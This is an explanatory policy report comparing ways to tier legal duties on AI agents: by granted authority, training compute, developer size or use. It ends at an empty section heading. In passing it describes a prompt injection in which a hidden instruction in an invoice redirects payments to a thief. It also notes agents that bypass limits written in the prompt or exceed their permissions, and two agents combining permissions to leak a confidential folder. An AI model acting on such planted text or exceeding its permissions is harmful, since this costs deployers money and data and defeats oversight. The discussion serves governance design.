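# Should duties on AI agents scale with the authority they are given, rather than with developer size or training compute?

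## What an agent's authority is, and what current rules measure instead

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools, to reach a goal a person has set. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, while an agent connected to the shop's systems can issue the refund, email the customer and correct the account. The supply of tools for agents has grown fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that act on other systems.

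Governments have started to write rules for AI agents. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compares thirteen instruments on agentic AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, including binding statutes and executive orders (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective*, 2026). Rules on AI usually sort systems, firms or actions into tiers, each with its own legal duties. The tiering variable is the property that decides the tier, which could be what an agent may do, how much computation went into its model, how large the model's developer is, or what the agent is for.

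Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no widely accepted definition of "agent" and compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's covers systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script in which a model fills one blank might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so a statute's wording could determine whether many systems are covered before any tier of duties applies.

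### How an agent acts

A small company might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. A surrounding program, the runtime, gives the model the company's instructions, the task and a description of each tool. When an invoice arrives, the model outputs a structured request that names a tool, such as the one for bank transfers, and specifies the payee and the sum. The runtime sends that request to the bank with a credential, a digital key that identifies the agent or the company. The bank's software checks what the credential permits, then makes or refuses the transfer. The runtime returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

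Permissions are the rules attached to the credential. They might let the agent read the balance but not make payments, or pay no more than £500 a day. An approval step makes the runtime hold certain requests back from the bank until a person agrees. A log records the requests, results and approvals.

A limit on an agent is more reliable when other software enforces it than when it is written in the prompt. The company could write "never pay more than £500" into the model's instructions, but the model may fail to follow them. If the company instead obtains a credential that the bank will refuse above £500, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, advises companies to block a tool outright where they can, since an agent may bypass or "forget" limits in its prompt. Anyone who wants to know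 an agent's authority should therefore look at the permissions that other software enforces and give little weight to what the prompt forbids.

### Capability, autonomy, authority and reversibility

Capability is how well an agent can do things if nothing stands in its way, and it comes largely from the model. A mediocre model can have access to a payroll system while a highly capable one has only a chat window and no tools. Companies seem to find capability easier to describe than authority. The foreword to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for businesses that adopt agents, identifies the main obstacle as the gap between what an agent can do and what a company should authorise it to do.

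Autonomy is how far an agent decides its own steps without human approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers choose it by design. In their example, an agent with the same model, tools and computer gets the same request each time, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes, through five levels: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the first level, the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked. By the third, the agent draws up the plan and does the work, and the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over.

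Granted authority is the set of actions an agent may take, as set by its tools, its permissions on them and any limits on value or volume. IMDA calls this the action-space. An agent can have high autonomy and very little authority. Feng and colleagues, who use "agency" for something close to authority, give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background, unwatched, with a calculator as its only tool. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly rates a robot vacuum cleaner as low in authority and medium in autonomy, and contrasts it with a personal assistant that can access several systems and act for its user.

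IMDA puts action-space and autonomy on two axes and places a software-engineering agent in each corner.

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot write to files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to open one; cannot write to files or browse the web | Browses the web and reads and modifies files, with human approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |

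The top-left agent can misread a file and waste an engineer's morning, while the top-right agent can release broken code to customers. Both work without supervision, so they would be hard to tell apart under a rule based only on autonomy.

IMDA lists human approval among the controls that limit both an agent's authority and its autonomy, which leaves open how to classify an agent that can make payments only after a person approves each one. Under the definitions used here, that agent has authority to pay but little autonomy in doing so. A legislature could reasonably treat a payment that needs approval as outside the agent's authority instead. It would have to specify which definition applies, because the choice determines whether adding an approval step moves an agent into a lower tier.

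Authority is even harder to define for computer-use agents. Such an agent uses a screen, mouse and keyboard, so it can do whatever a person could do on that machine, even if nobody has listed those actions. Its granted authority is broad unless somebody narrows it.

Reversibility is a property of actions, and only indirectly of agents. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with reasonable effort or expense. Examples include settling a payment, sending an email, and deleting data without a backup. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can move a wrong booking, with one that emails people outside the company. It adds that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers further obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract. Reversibility also depends on where the agent is used. Deleting a database is a nuisance if the company backed it up the night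 before but may be ruinous if it did not, even if the agent's permissions are the same in both cases.

### From granted to effective authority

A list of permissions can understate what an agent can bring about. In *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control, Miller and Shapiro distinguish the actions a program may perform directly from the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Bob can still read the text if Alice sends him copies, and this breaks no rule of the system. Karp (2026) gives a simpler example in a forum discussion. Someone who only has permission to call a service can in effect update a database if the service updates it in response to the call.

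Both sources use "authority" for this wider reach. This report calls it "effective authority", meaning what an agent can in fact bring about, including through combined permissions, other agents or weak boundaries. Suppose one office agent can read a confidential folder but can't send email, while a second can send email but can't open the folder. Each agent's permissions look harmless on their own, but if the first agent can pass messages to the second, together they can leak the folder's contents.

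Outsiders can also use an agent's authority. The invoice in the payment example might contain a hidden instruction to use a different bank account. If the model follows it, the money goes to a thief, even though the credential is valid and the sum is under the limit. Security researchers call such planted text prompt injection, and they call a program tricked into misusing its own valid permissions a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues argue that prompt injection is best understood as a way round authorisation, since untrusted text ends up controlling how the user's authority is used. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the same weakness and reserves standing permissions for routine tasks that are low in criticality and easy to reverse.

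Miller and Shapiro show that an inspector can work out a cautious outer bound on effective authority from the arrangement of permissions alone. For any given effect, the analysis returns "no" or "maybe". To resolve a "maybe", the inspector has to know how each program along the path behaves, which is feasible for short, fixed programs. Language models are much less predictable, so for agents the outer bound may often be the only dependable estimate, and it may be very wide.

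### Who sets the permissions

An AI agent that makes payments can involve several parties. The developer trains the model. A platform provider supplies the software on which others build and run agents, and tool providers offer connections to banks, calendars or databases. An application company may assemble these into a product. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, and the user gives it tasks. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as a bank does when it builds an agent for its own staff.

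In the layered scheme of Surapani and colleagues, the deployer picks the model and the tools, sets the policies, issues the credentials and takes on operational responsibility. Users and platform providers have a smaller say. Users may add limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain sum. IMDA advises, as a rule of thumb, that no user should be able to give an agent more access than the user has. Platform providers choose the defaults, which many deployers probably leave alone. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat applications such as Telegram and Slack, launched with limited security controls and permissive settings, and IMDA tells companies to tighten them before use. The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) warns that misconfigured permissions can also give an agent broader access than anyone intended.

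Agents can also pass on their authority by handing part of a task to a sub-agent. One way to control this is to use a credential that states its own limits. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can then stop any later holder from expanding the permissions, even if a model chose the original ones.

This account mostly leaves out the developer. A company that sells access to a model may have little idea whether a customer has connected it to a recipe collection or a treasury account, and the customer may not know how much compute the training took. The choice of tiering variable therefore largely determines who bears the duties. Tiers based on authority naturally assign them to deployers, while tiers based on compute or company size assign them to developers.

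### The four candidate variables

If duties scaled with authority, they would grow with what an agent may do and how hard its actions are to undo. The closest thing to a national rule of this kind is a set of opinions that three Chinese government bodies issued in May 2026. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the opinions call for boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. They are only a partial example, because they also tie filing, testing and recalls to the sector and the potential impact.

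Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). A recital in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", but compute does not measure what an agent is permitted to do.

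Rules usually measure developer size by revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) combines revenue with training compute and applies its fullest set of duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Use-based rules depend on what a system is used for. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties for those uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. The list covers software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to consider and an agent that ranks them and sends the rejections itself, but not an agent that buys a company's office supplies, however large its budget.

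### What the duties are, and how to judge a tier

Registration puts an agent on an official list before or soon after release. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a US federal registry of trusted agents and a duty on agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes an "Autonomy Passport" for agents with advanced capabilities such as handling money, controlling devices or running code. Despite the name, those examples are closer to authority than to autonomy. Each agent's entry would record what it can do, where it can operate, how the company tested it and who to call in an emergency.

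Other duties apply before or during use. Testing checks an agent before release. Logging lets people trace an action afterwards to an agent and a responsible person. Human approval holds chosen actions until somebody agrees to them. IMDA suggests it for permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages, but warns that people who approve actions all day grow tired and start to trust the machine too readily. Incident reporting alerts the authorities when something has gone wrong, and the *EU AI Act* already requires it for models with systemic risk. Compulsory insurance would require deployers to insure against damage their agents cause, much as drivers must insure their cars.

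These duties differ in how much work they take and in who is best placed to carry them out. A developer can test a model thoroughly but may be unable to log what a customer's agent does with a bank account. A company registers an agent only once, but human approval takes staff time for every action.

A tiering variable can do well or badly on four counts:

- Fit with harm. Agents in the higher tiers should cause more harm, or worse harm, than agents in the lower ones. Where they do not, the duties burden safe systems and miss dangerous ones.
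- Resistance to gaming. A firm should not be able to drop a tier cheaply while its agent stays as dangerous as before. One warning sign is bunching, an unusual number of firms or products just below a threshold.
- Administrability. A regulator and a firm looking at the same agent should reach the same tier at tolerable cost, and the answer should last. A developer can total up a model's training compute when the run ends. A deployer can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon, and IMDA expects agents to need permissions that shift with the task.
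- Burden on small firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed and weighs most on companies with few staff. Compute and revenue thresholds leave most small companies out altogether. A two-person business can give an agent control of its bank account, so tiers by authority could reach it.

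## The case for scaling duties to granted authority

The argument for authority-based duties starts from the fact that a language model only produces text. Harm occurs a step later, when a bank accepts a transfer or a server deletes a file. That step needs a permission, and whoever granted it could have withheld it, capped it, or kept the right to approve each use. Duties that grow with permissions therefore fall on a party that can easily prevent the loss, and they grow with the size of the loss that party has made possible.

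### A simple model of expected loss

The expected loss from an agent over a month is roughly:

**expected loss = number of actions × chance of a harmful error × (loss per error − recoverable part)**

Authority fixes, or at least limits, three of the four terms. A bank can cap how many payments the agent makes in a day and how large each one is. The kind of action also affects how much can be recovered, since a company can reschedule a meeting booked by mistake but may never recover money sent to a thief. Capability mainly affects the fourth term, the error rate. Autonomy affects it too, because a person who checks each payment will catch some errors before any money is lost.

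In an invented example, a five-person accounting firm uses an AI agent to pay suppliers on behalf of its clients. The agent runs on a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and sends 400 payments a month without approval. If one payment in 200 goes wrong, the firm makes two bad payments a month on average. If the average bad payment is £1,500 and the firm recovers a fifth of the money, it loses £1,200 on each, or £2,400 a month. A model that made half as many errors would cut the monthly loss to £1,200.

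Now suppose the firm keeps the old model but has its bank hold every payment above £500 until a bookkeeper approves it. Of the 400 payments, 300 are for £500 or less and average £200. These go out without approval, at an expected loss of £240. The other 100 average £5,400. If the bookkeeper catches four in five of the mistakes among them, the expected loss on these payments is £432. The total is £672, so changing one permission reduces the expected loss more than halving the error rate does.

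The gap widens if someone attacks the agent. A hidden instruction in an invoice can push the chance of a harmful error close to 1, whatever the model's record in testing. Without a cap, a thief could drain the account. If the bank allows at most £5,000 a day in unapproved payments, the firm can lose no more than that in a day through such payments, whether the model is good, bad or hijacked. This is probably the best argument for scaling duties to authority. The bank's limit stays the same until somebody changes it, while an error rate varies with the task, the model version and the skill of attackers, so nobody can measure that rate once and rely on the result.

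The formula is crude. It treats errors as separate events, though an agent that misreads one supplier's bank details may misdirect every payment to that supplier. It also assumes that agents stay within their permissions, which they do not always do.

### Two agents under four rules

Unlike the accounting firm's agent, a large developer's search assistant can't change anything. It only reads public web pages and writes answers.

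| Tiering variable | Accounting firm's payment agent | Large developer's search assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute (the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP) | No extra duties, since the model is far below the threshold | Extra duties on the developer if the model is above the threshold |
| Developer size (California's SB 53, which also uses compute) | No extra duties | Full duties if the model also meets the compute test |
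| Use (the AI Act's high-risk list) | No extra duties, since paying suppliers is not on the list | No extra duties, since general web search is not on the list |
| Granted authority | Heaviest duties, since the agent can make irreversible payments without approval | Lightest duties |

Only a rule based on authority puts heavier duties on an agent because it can empty a client's account. Rules based on training compute or developer size would add no duties even if the firm using the agent doubled the agent's payment limit every month.

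A system with little authority can still cause larger total losses if it is used often enough. Suppose the search assistant answers 300 million queries a month, and one answer in 100,000 leads somebody to lose £20. The total loss is £60,000 a month, 25 times the accounting firm's. A supporter of authority tiers can reply that the loss per action matters more for human approval. The firm loses £6 for each payment its agent sends, and a bookkeeper on £20 an hour can check a payment for one minute at a cost of about 33p. The assistant loses a fiftieth of a penny per answer, so any human check would cost more than the loss it prevented. This is a good reply for human approval but a much weaker one for testing, because a developer can pay for testing once and spread the cost over every answer.

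The authority rule also puts the duties on a different party. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation that authorises a high-impact action and bears the consequences should have the final say over it. A model provider may know its model best, but it does not know the customer's contracts, approval chain or local regulations. Wang calls giving providers the final say "authority without consequence". Wang is a company author recommending their own earlier design for approving and recording actions, so the paper is not a neutral comparison. Wang would also keep strong controls on providers for the most dangerous capabilities, because a provider can often detect those before any customer could, and this concession weakens the pure version of the case.

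### How long an agent may act alone

Two recent proposals turn this general idea into something a regulator could apply, but they measure different things. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes limiting how long an agent acts without a person, which is a measure of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents mostly on what they are permitted to do and how far the consequences could spread, which is closer to authority. Feng and colleagues' five levels measure only autonomy.

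Osogami, who works at IBM Research in Tokyo, is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe. He accepts that training compute has predicted the performance and risks of most existing language models fairly well, because they share an architecture and differ mainly in size and data. But a compute threshold assumes that a modest increase in compute should not change risk much. If models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP have shown very low risk, for example, a regulator might infer that models at 10^25 are also low-risk. Osogami argues that this inference fails for agents that gain much of their ability after training, by searching through many possible plans before they act.

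Osogami argues that counting the computation used at run time would not solve the problem. Researchers understand much less about how ability grows with run-time computation than with training computation, and the growth depends on the task and the model. Several people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other. One run can store its results for another to use, so it is unclear where a run ends. An agent that keeps learning can also turn a long chain of reasoning into a habit and later get the same result with little computation.

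Osogami therefore proposes to regulate sequences of actions. People design an agent's set of possible actions, so they can exclude anything dangerous in itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. What remains is the danger that many harmless actions add up to a harmful result. The formal argument runs as follows:

1. The state of the world after the agent's last action depends on that action and on the state just before it.
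2. The state just before it depends in the same way on the previous action and the previous state. Tracing this back, the final state depends on the starting state and the whole sequence of actions.
3. Nobody can fully observe the starting state. The regulator therefore judges the sequence alone, and accepts it only if it carries low risk from any starting state that would normally arise without the agent.
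4. Suppose there is enough evidence that every sequence of T−1 actions carries very low risk. Sequences of T actions then count as low risk, and the agent may take T actions in a row before a person steps in.

As evidence accumulates about sequences of length T, the regulator can allow length T+1. Osogami intends this process to be slow. The count could cover only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, rather than every internal step. For several agents working together, Osogami replaces the sequence with a graph of all their actions and limits its size, but has no solution for agents that combine by chance.

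The weak point is the evidence in step 4. An agent with 20 possible actions has about ten trillion possible sequences of length ten, and any record of past behaviour covers only a tiny sample of them. Moving from T−1 to T therefore assumes that risk changes smoothly, much like the assumption Osogami criticises for compute. It may be more reasonable here, since one more action is a small, well-defined change. Osogami also acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of risk, and argues only that the set of dangerous sequences grows as sequences get longer.

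Limiting the number of actions an agent can take may not reduce everyday harm. The accounting firm's agent might need only three actions to read an invoice, match it to an order and send the payment, so a limit of five would leave its expected loss unchanged. A research agent that opens 200 web pages would exceed the same limit even if it could not spend money.

Osogami's scheme also takes authority into account. A developer or deployer would give a regulator the set of actions the agent may take alone, the longest sequence it may take before a person intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would then set different limits for different kinds of agent, so one that controls physical devices could get a shorter limit than one that only generates text and images. Osogami suggests that the agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit. A counter in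 the surrounding software would be safer, because models don't reliably restrain themselves.

### Autonomy levels and certificates

At the fourth of Feng and colleagues' five levels, the user only approves consequential actions or helps when the agent gets stuck. At the fifth, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues propose certifying agents by level. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The outside body could be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests and issue a digital certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.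 Agents at the fourth and fifth levels might face stricter testing of the parts that plan long-term.

To find an agent's level, the outside body would first run it on a set of tasks with no help. An agent that reaches the required success rate alone is at level five. If it fails, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help in later rounds, until the agent passes. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, but a more capable agent will need less help to pass. The test may therefore partly measure capability, which the levels were meant to leave out.

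A certificate for autonomy alone would not distinguish the accounting firm's agent from an unsupervised agent whose only tool is a calculator. The certificate does partly reflect authority, because it is valid only for a particular model, set of tools and environment. If the firm gave its agent a new tool that could change a database, the certificate would lapse and the developer would have to renew it, though a minor change could get a faster review.

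Feng and colleagues also give an example that supports scaling duties to authority. Suppose a company's safety test classifies an agent as dangerous if it can earn money by itself. The test would flag a level-five agent but not a level-four agent, which needs a user's approval. If the approval is a single click, the two carry similar risks. An approval step makes an agent safer only if the person approving is likely to refuse bad requests.

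### Scoring agents on twelve dimensions

ARC is a method companies can use to classify the agents they build for their own use. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. Five describe what the agent may do: its action authority, the systems it can reach, its control over other agents, the sensitivity of the data it can read, and the paths by which data can leave. Four describe how far the consequences go: the scope of its decisions, the number of people affected (the "blast radius"), reversibility, and the harm that could come from combining pieces of data. Two describe how it works without people: its autonomy and its "temporal coupling", meaning whether its actions set off further actions. The last is how long the agent keeps memories.

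An agent scores 1 for action authority if it only reads or advises, 2 if it creates or changes content, and 3 if it has full authority to execute transactions. Reversibility scores range from fully reversible to "irreversible or cascading".

An agent's tier matches its highest score on any dimension, so a single 3 puts it in Tier 3. An agent at the fifth autonomy level goes into Tier 3 whatever its other scores, and levels three and four can move a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2. ARC also averages the scores and treats 1.5 or more as medium risk, but this never changes the result, because an agent that averages 1.5 must have at least one score above 1, which already puts it in Tier 2 or higher. A group of agents takes the highest tier of any member.

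The recommended controls increase with each tier. Tier 1 calls for documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Tier 2 adds limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and an agent at that level may need approval from the company's board.

Liu and colleagues apply the rubric to seven typical agents.

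| Agent | Action authority | Reversibility | Highest-scoring dimensions | Total (out of 36) | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous agent | 2 | 2 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, memory, data sensitivity (3) | 28 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 2 | 2 | System reach, data paths (3) | 25 | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 3 | 3 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility (3) | 23 | 3 |
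| Decision support | 1 | 1 | Data sensitivity (3) | 17 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 1 | 1 | Autonomy, memory, data sensitivity (2) | 15 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1 | 1 | Memory, data sensitivity (2) | 14 | 2 |
| Code autocomplete | 1 | 1 | Memory, data sensitivity (2) | 14 | 2 |

The transaction agent's scores are hard to explain. Liu and colleagues describe it as a tool that companies use to execute purchases and payments, yet they give it 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises, and treat its actions as fully reversible. Under the rubric's wording, it should score 3 for authority, which would put it in Tier 3. Instead, it is in a lower tier than an agent that only advises a doctor or banker. The scores are illustrations, and Liu and colleagues add that Tier 2 is arguably the minimum for a transaction agent that deals with customers. But if the rubric's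 designers can produce this result, other assessors may also disagree about scores.

None of the seven agents in the table is in Tier 1, not even an autocomplete tool that does nothing until a programmer accepts its suggestion. With twelve dimensions, almost any useful agent will score above 1 on something. The accounting firm's agent would be in Tier 3 because it executes transactions, but so would the large developer's search assistant, because anything that faces the public scores 3 for blast radius. Liu and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that no number of safe properties should offset one dangerous one. That is sensible for a few well-chosen properties, but with twelve it puts very different agents in the same tier.

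### Singapore's factors and the Dayos helpdesk

The guidance from Singapore's regulator, IMDA, is the official text closest to the expected-loss model. It treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and lists five factors for each.

The impact factors are how much error the domain can tolerate, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions, and how easily someone can reverse them. Scope covers whether the agent can write to a database or only read it, and whether it has a few fixed tools or can use a whole computer. The likelihood factors are autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to external systems, reliance on an outside supplier, and the complexity of the whole system. External systems appear on both lists because an agent can leak data to them or overload them, and can pick up malicious instructions from them.

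Most of IMDA's impact factors are parts of granted authority, while autonomy is a likelihood factor, as in the model above. Neither list includes training compute or developer size. IMDA says its factors are not exhaustive. It does not weight them or turn them into tiers, so two companies could use the same list and treat the same agent differently.

One company in IMDA's guidance, the Singapore-based business-software firm Dayos, built tiers when it replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos assessed each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step.

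About 60% of requests, including password resets, access requests and status inquiries, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a fix, and the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning. Another 30%, such as corrections to the chart of accounts or failed connections between systems, went into the middle tier. For these, the agent reads the logs, finds the likely cause and proposes a solution, which a qualified engineer must approve before it is carried out. The remaining 10% covers software releases to live systems and changes to security or permissions. The agent does not handle these.

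Dayos set rules by action rather than by agent, so one agent works under three sets of rules and engineers spend their time on 40% of the requests. A law could likewise require approval for a few irreversible actions without requiring it for everything else the agent does.

The case is weaker evidence that the tiers prevent harm. The account gives no error rates for any tier, and it comes from a company that sells the platform behind the agent. The boundaries between tiers are also debatable. "Access requests" are in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, though granting an access request often means changing a permission. A password reset is also only partly reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, staff can reset it again, but they can't retrieve the files the impostor copied.

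### China's Opinions and the EU's advisers

China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 are the clearest official statement that an agent's authority should be graded. They sort decisions into three classes: those for the user alone, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those left to the agent alone. In the Geopolitechs translation, users must also keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the "ultimate decision-making authority" over them, and agents must not exceed what the user has authorised.

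The passage does not assign any particular decision to a class. Geopolitechs lists some of the unanswered questions, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files, email customers or approve loans. An official quoted in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) linked the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control to agents' high autonomy and elevated permissions.

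The duties themselves depend instead on the sector and the potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators also decide where agents may operate. Agents used for everyday entertainment and office work face lighter rules, based on self-assessment, reporting and oversight by platforms. The accounting firm's agent could belong to either group, depending on whether regulators classify its work as finance or office work. The size of the payments it can make would matter only as part of its potential impact.

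Accounts differ on how binding the Opinions are. *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, calls them guidelines, while Geopolitechs writes that firms in sensitive sectors "will face" filing requirements and recalls. The wording mostly supports reading them as guidelines. The preamble, which Sinocism prints in Chinese and English, presents them as a way to carry out the State Council's "AI+" plan. The passage on decision authority sets no deadline or penalty. Another passage calls for faster research into policies and regulations for agents, which suggests that the binding rules are still to come. According to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's 2026 legislative plan also called for faster work on AI legislation. Most likely, then, the Opinions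 direct officials and show companies what to expect, and enforceable duties will come from other laws.

In Europe, support for the idea comes from advisers rather than legislators. On 16 November 2026, two bodies that advise the European Commission, one on science and one on ethics, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. It recommends that lower-risk applications move faster, while "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments" get stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. Because the criteria are joined by "or", an agent whose actions are hard to undo would qualify even if its use is not on the AI Act's high-risk list and a person supervises it.

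The advisers want the Commission to enforce the AI Act fully and do not propose replacing the existing rules. They also ask for more European capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Their statement supports reversibility as an additional criterion for duties and does not rule out using compute and use as criteria too.

### A specimen rule

A three-tier rule can combine the more workable parts of these proposals. Its sums and periods are placeholders, and a legislature would have to set the actual values.

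| Tier | The agent may | Duties on the deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read public or non-confidential data, draft text, and make changes in the deployer's own systems that staff can fully undo within a day | Keep a current list of the agent's tools, permissions and limits; keep logs for six months |
| 2 | Read confidential or personal data, send messages outside the organisation, change records that staff can restore only with effort, or pay up to £500 at a time and £5,000 a day | Tier 1 duties, plus testing before use, a named person who can stop the agent, and reports of serious incidents |
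| 3 | Make payments above either limit, enter into contracts, delete data that has no backup, change security settings or other people's permissions, or control machinery that could injure someone | Tier 2 duties, plus registration, a yearly outside test, and insurance |

Five conditions go with the table:

- The most serious action the agent may take decides its tier, as in ARC, but only the actions in the table count.
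- A limit counts only if software outside the model enforces it. An instruction in the prompt does not.
- An action that needs a person's approval counts one tier lower, but never below Tier 2 if it would otherwise be in Tier 3. Software outside the model must hold the action until a named person agrees.
- Agents that can pass data or tasks to one another count as a single agent with all their permissions combined.
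- The deployer must classify the agent again before giving it a new tool or a higher limit.

Some of these choices are compromises. Nobody can unsend an email, so a strict test of reversibility would put every agent that writes to customers in Tier 3. That would cover a large share of ordinary office assistants, so the table puts these agents in Tier 2 instead. Reading confidential data is in Tier 2 for a similar reason, although a leak can be just as permanent as a payment.

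The accounting firm's agent is in Tier 3 because it can send payments of any size without approval. If the bank holds every payment above £500 until the bookkeeper approves it, and caps the rest at £5,000 a day, the agent drops to Tier 2. In the invented figures above, the same change cuts the firm's expected loss from £2,400 a month to £672, so the firm gets lighter duties for making its agent safer. The search assistant is in Tier 1 while it reads only public pages. If the developer lets users connect their email accounts, the assistant moves to Tier 2, even though the model, its training compute and the developer's size have not changed.

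The discount for human approval depends on the approver having time to check. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) describes a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. The clerk may change any placement, but has 40 minutes to check 200 names, or 12 seconds each. A bookkeeper with the same workload would satisfy the specimen rule's wording but catch far fewer than four in five mistakes. A legislature could limit how many approvals one person may give in an hour, or require deployers to record how often approvers refuse.

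## The case for duties on makers of the most powerful models

A deployer can cap an agent's payments, but it can't easily find out whether the model behind the agent could help someone make a biological weapon. It also doesn't guard the servers from which a thief might copy that model. Testing the model and securing those servers fall to the developer, mostly before any customer gets access. Some lawmakers and researchers therefore want the heaviest duties to fall on the few companies that make the most powerful models. They identify those companies mainly by the amount of computation used to train a model or by the firm's size or spending.

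### Counting training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts bit by bit. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are short words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out a correction. This gives a common estimate:

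**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Osogami estimates the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by multiplying its 405 billion parameters by its 15 trillion training tokens, then by six. The result is about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the 10^26 in California's SB 53. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold.

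The formula covers pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model further, for instance by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and the training program rewards success. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pretraining once took about 99% of training compute, and that by 2025 observers put the later stages at 10% to 20%. A statute also has to specify whether to count computation that is harder to classify, such as when a developer uses one model to write training text for another or restarts a failed run from a saved copy.

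Training compute is attractive as a measure mostly for practical reasons. A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of training text before training starts, so it can know months ahead which duties will apply. Nobody has to agree on a test for danger first. Compute has also been a decent guide to ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls it a useful proxy for capabilities, and even Osogami accepts this for most existing language models. Very large training runs are also so expensive that few firms attempt them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

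In the EU, a developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Unless it successfully argues that the model is an exception, it must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the Commission can also designate smaller models that pose such risks.

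*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that warrant notification and a closer look, then using evaluations to help decide which safeguards are appropriate. The filter can be rough as long as the dangerous models end up above the threshold. It doesn't need to mark the point where models become dangerous, and critics are right that nobody has shown 10^25 or 10^26 operations to be that point.

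### Regulating the firm

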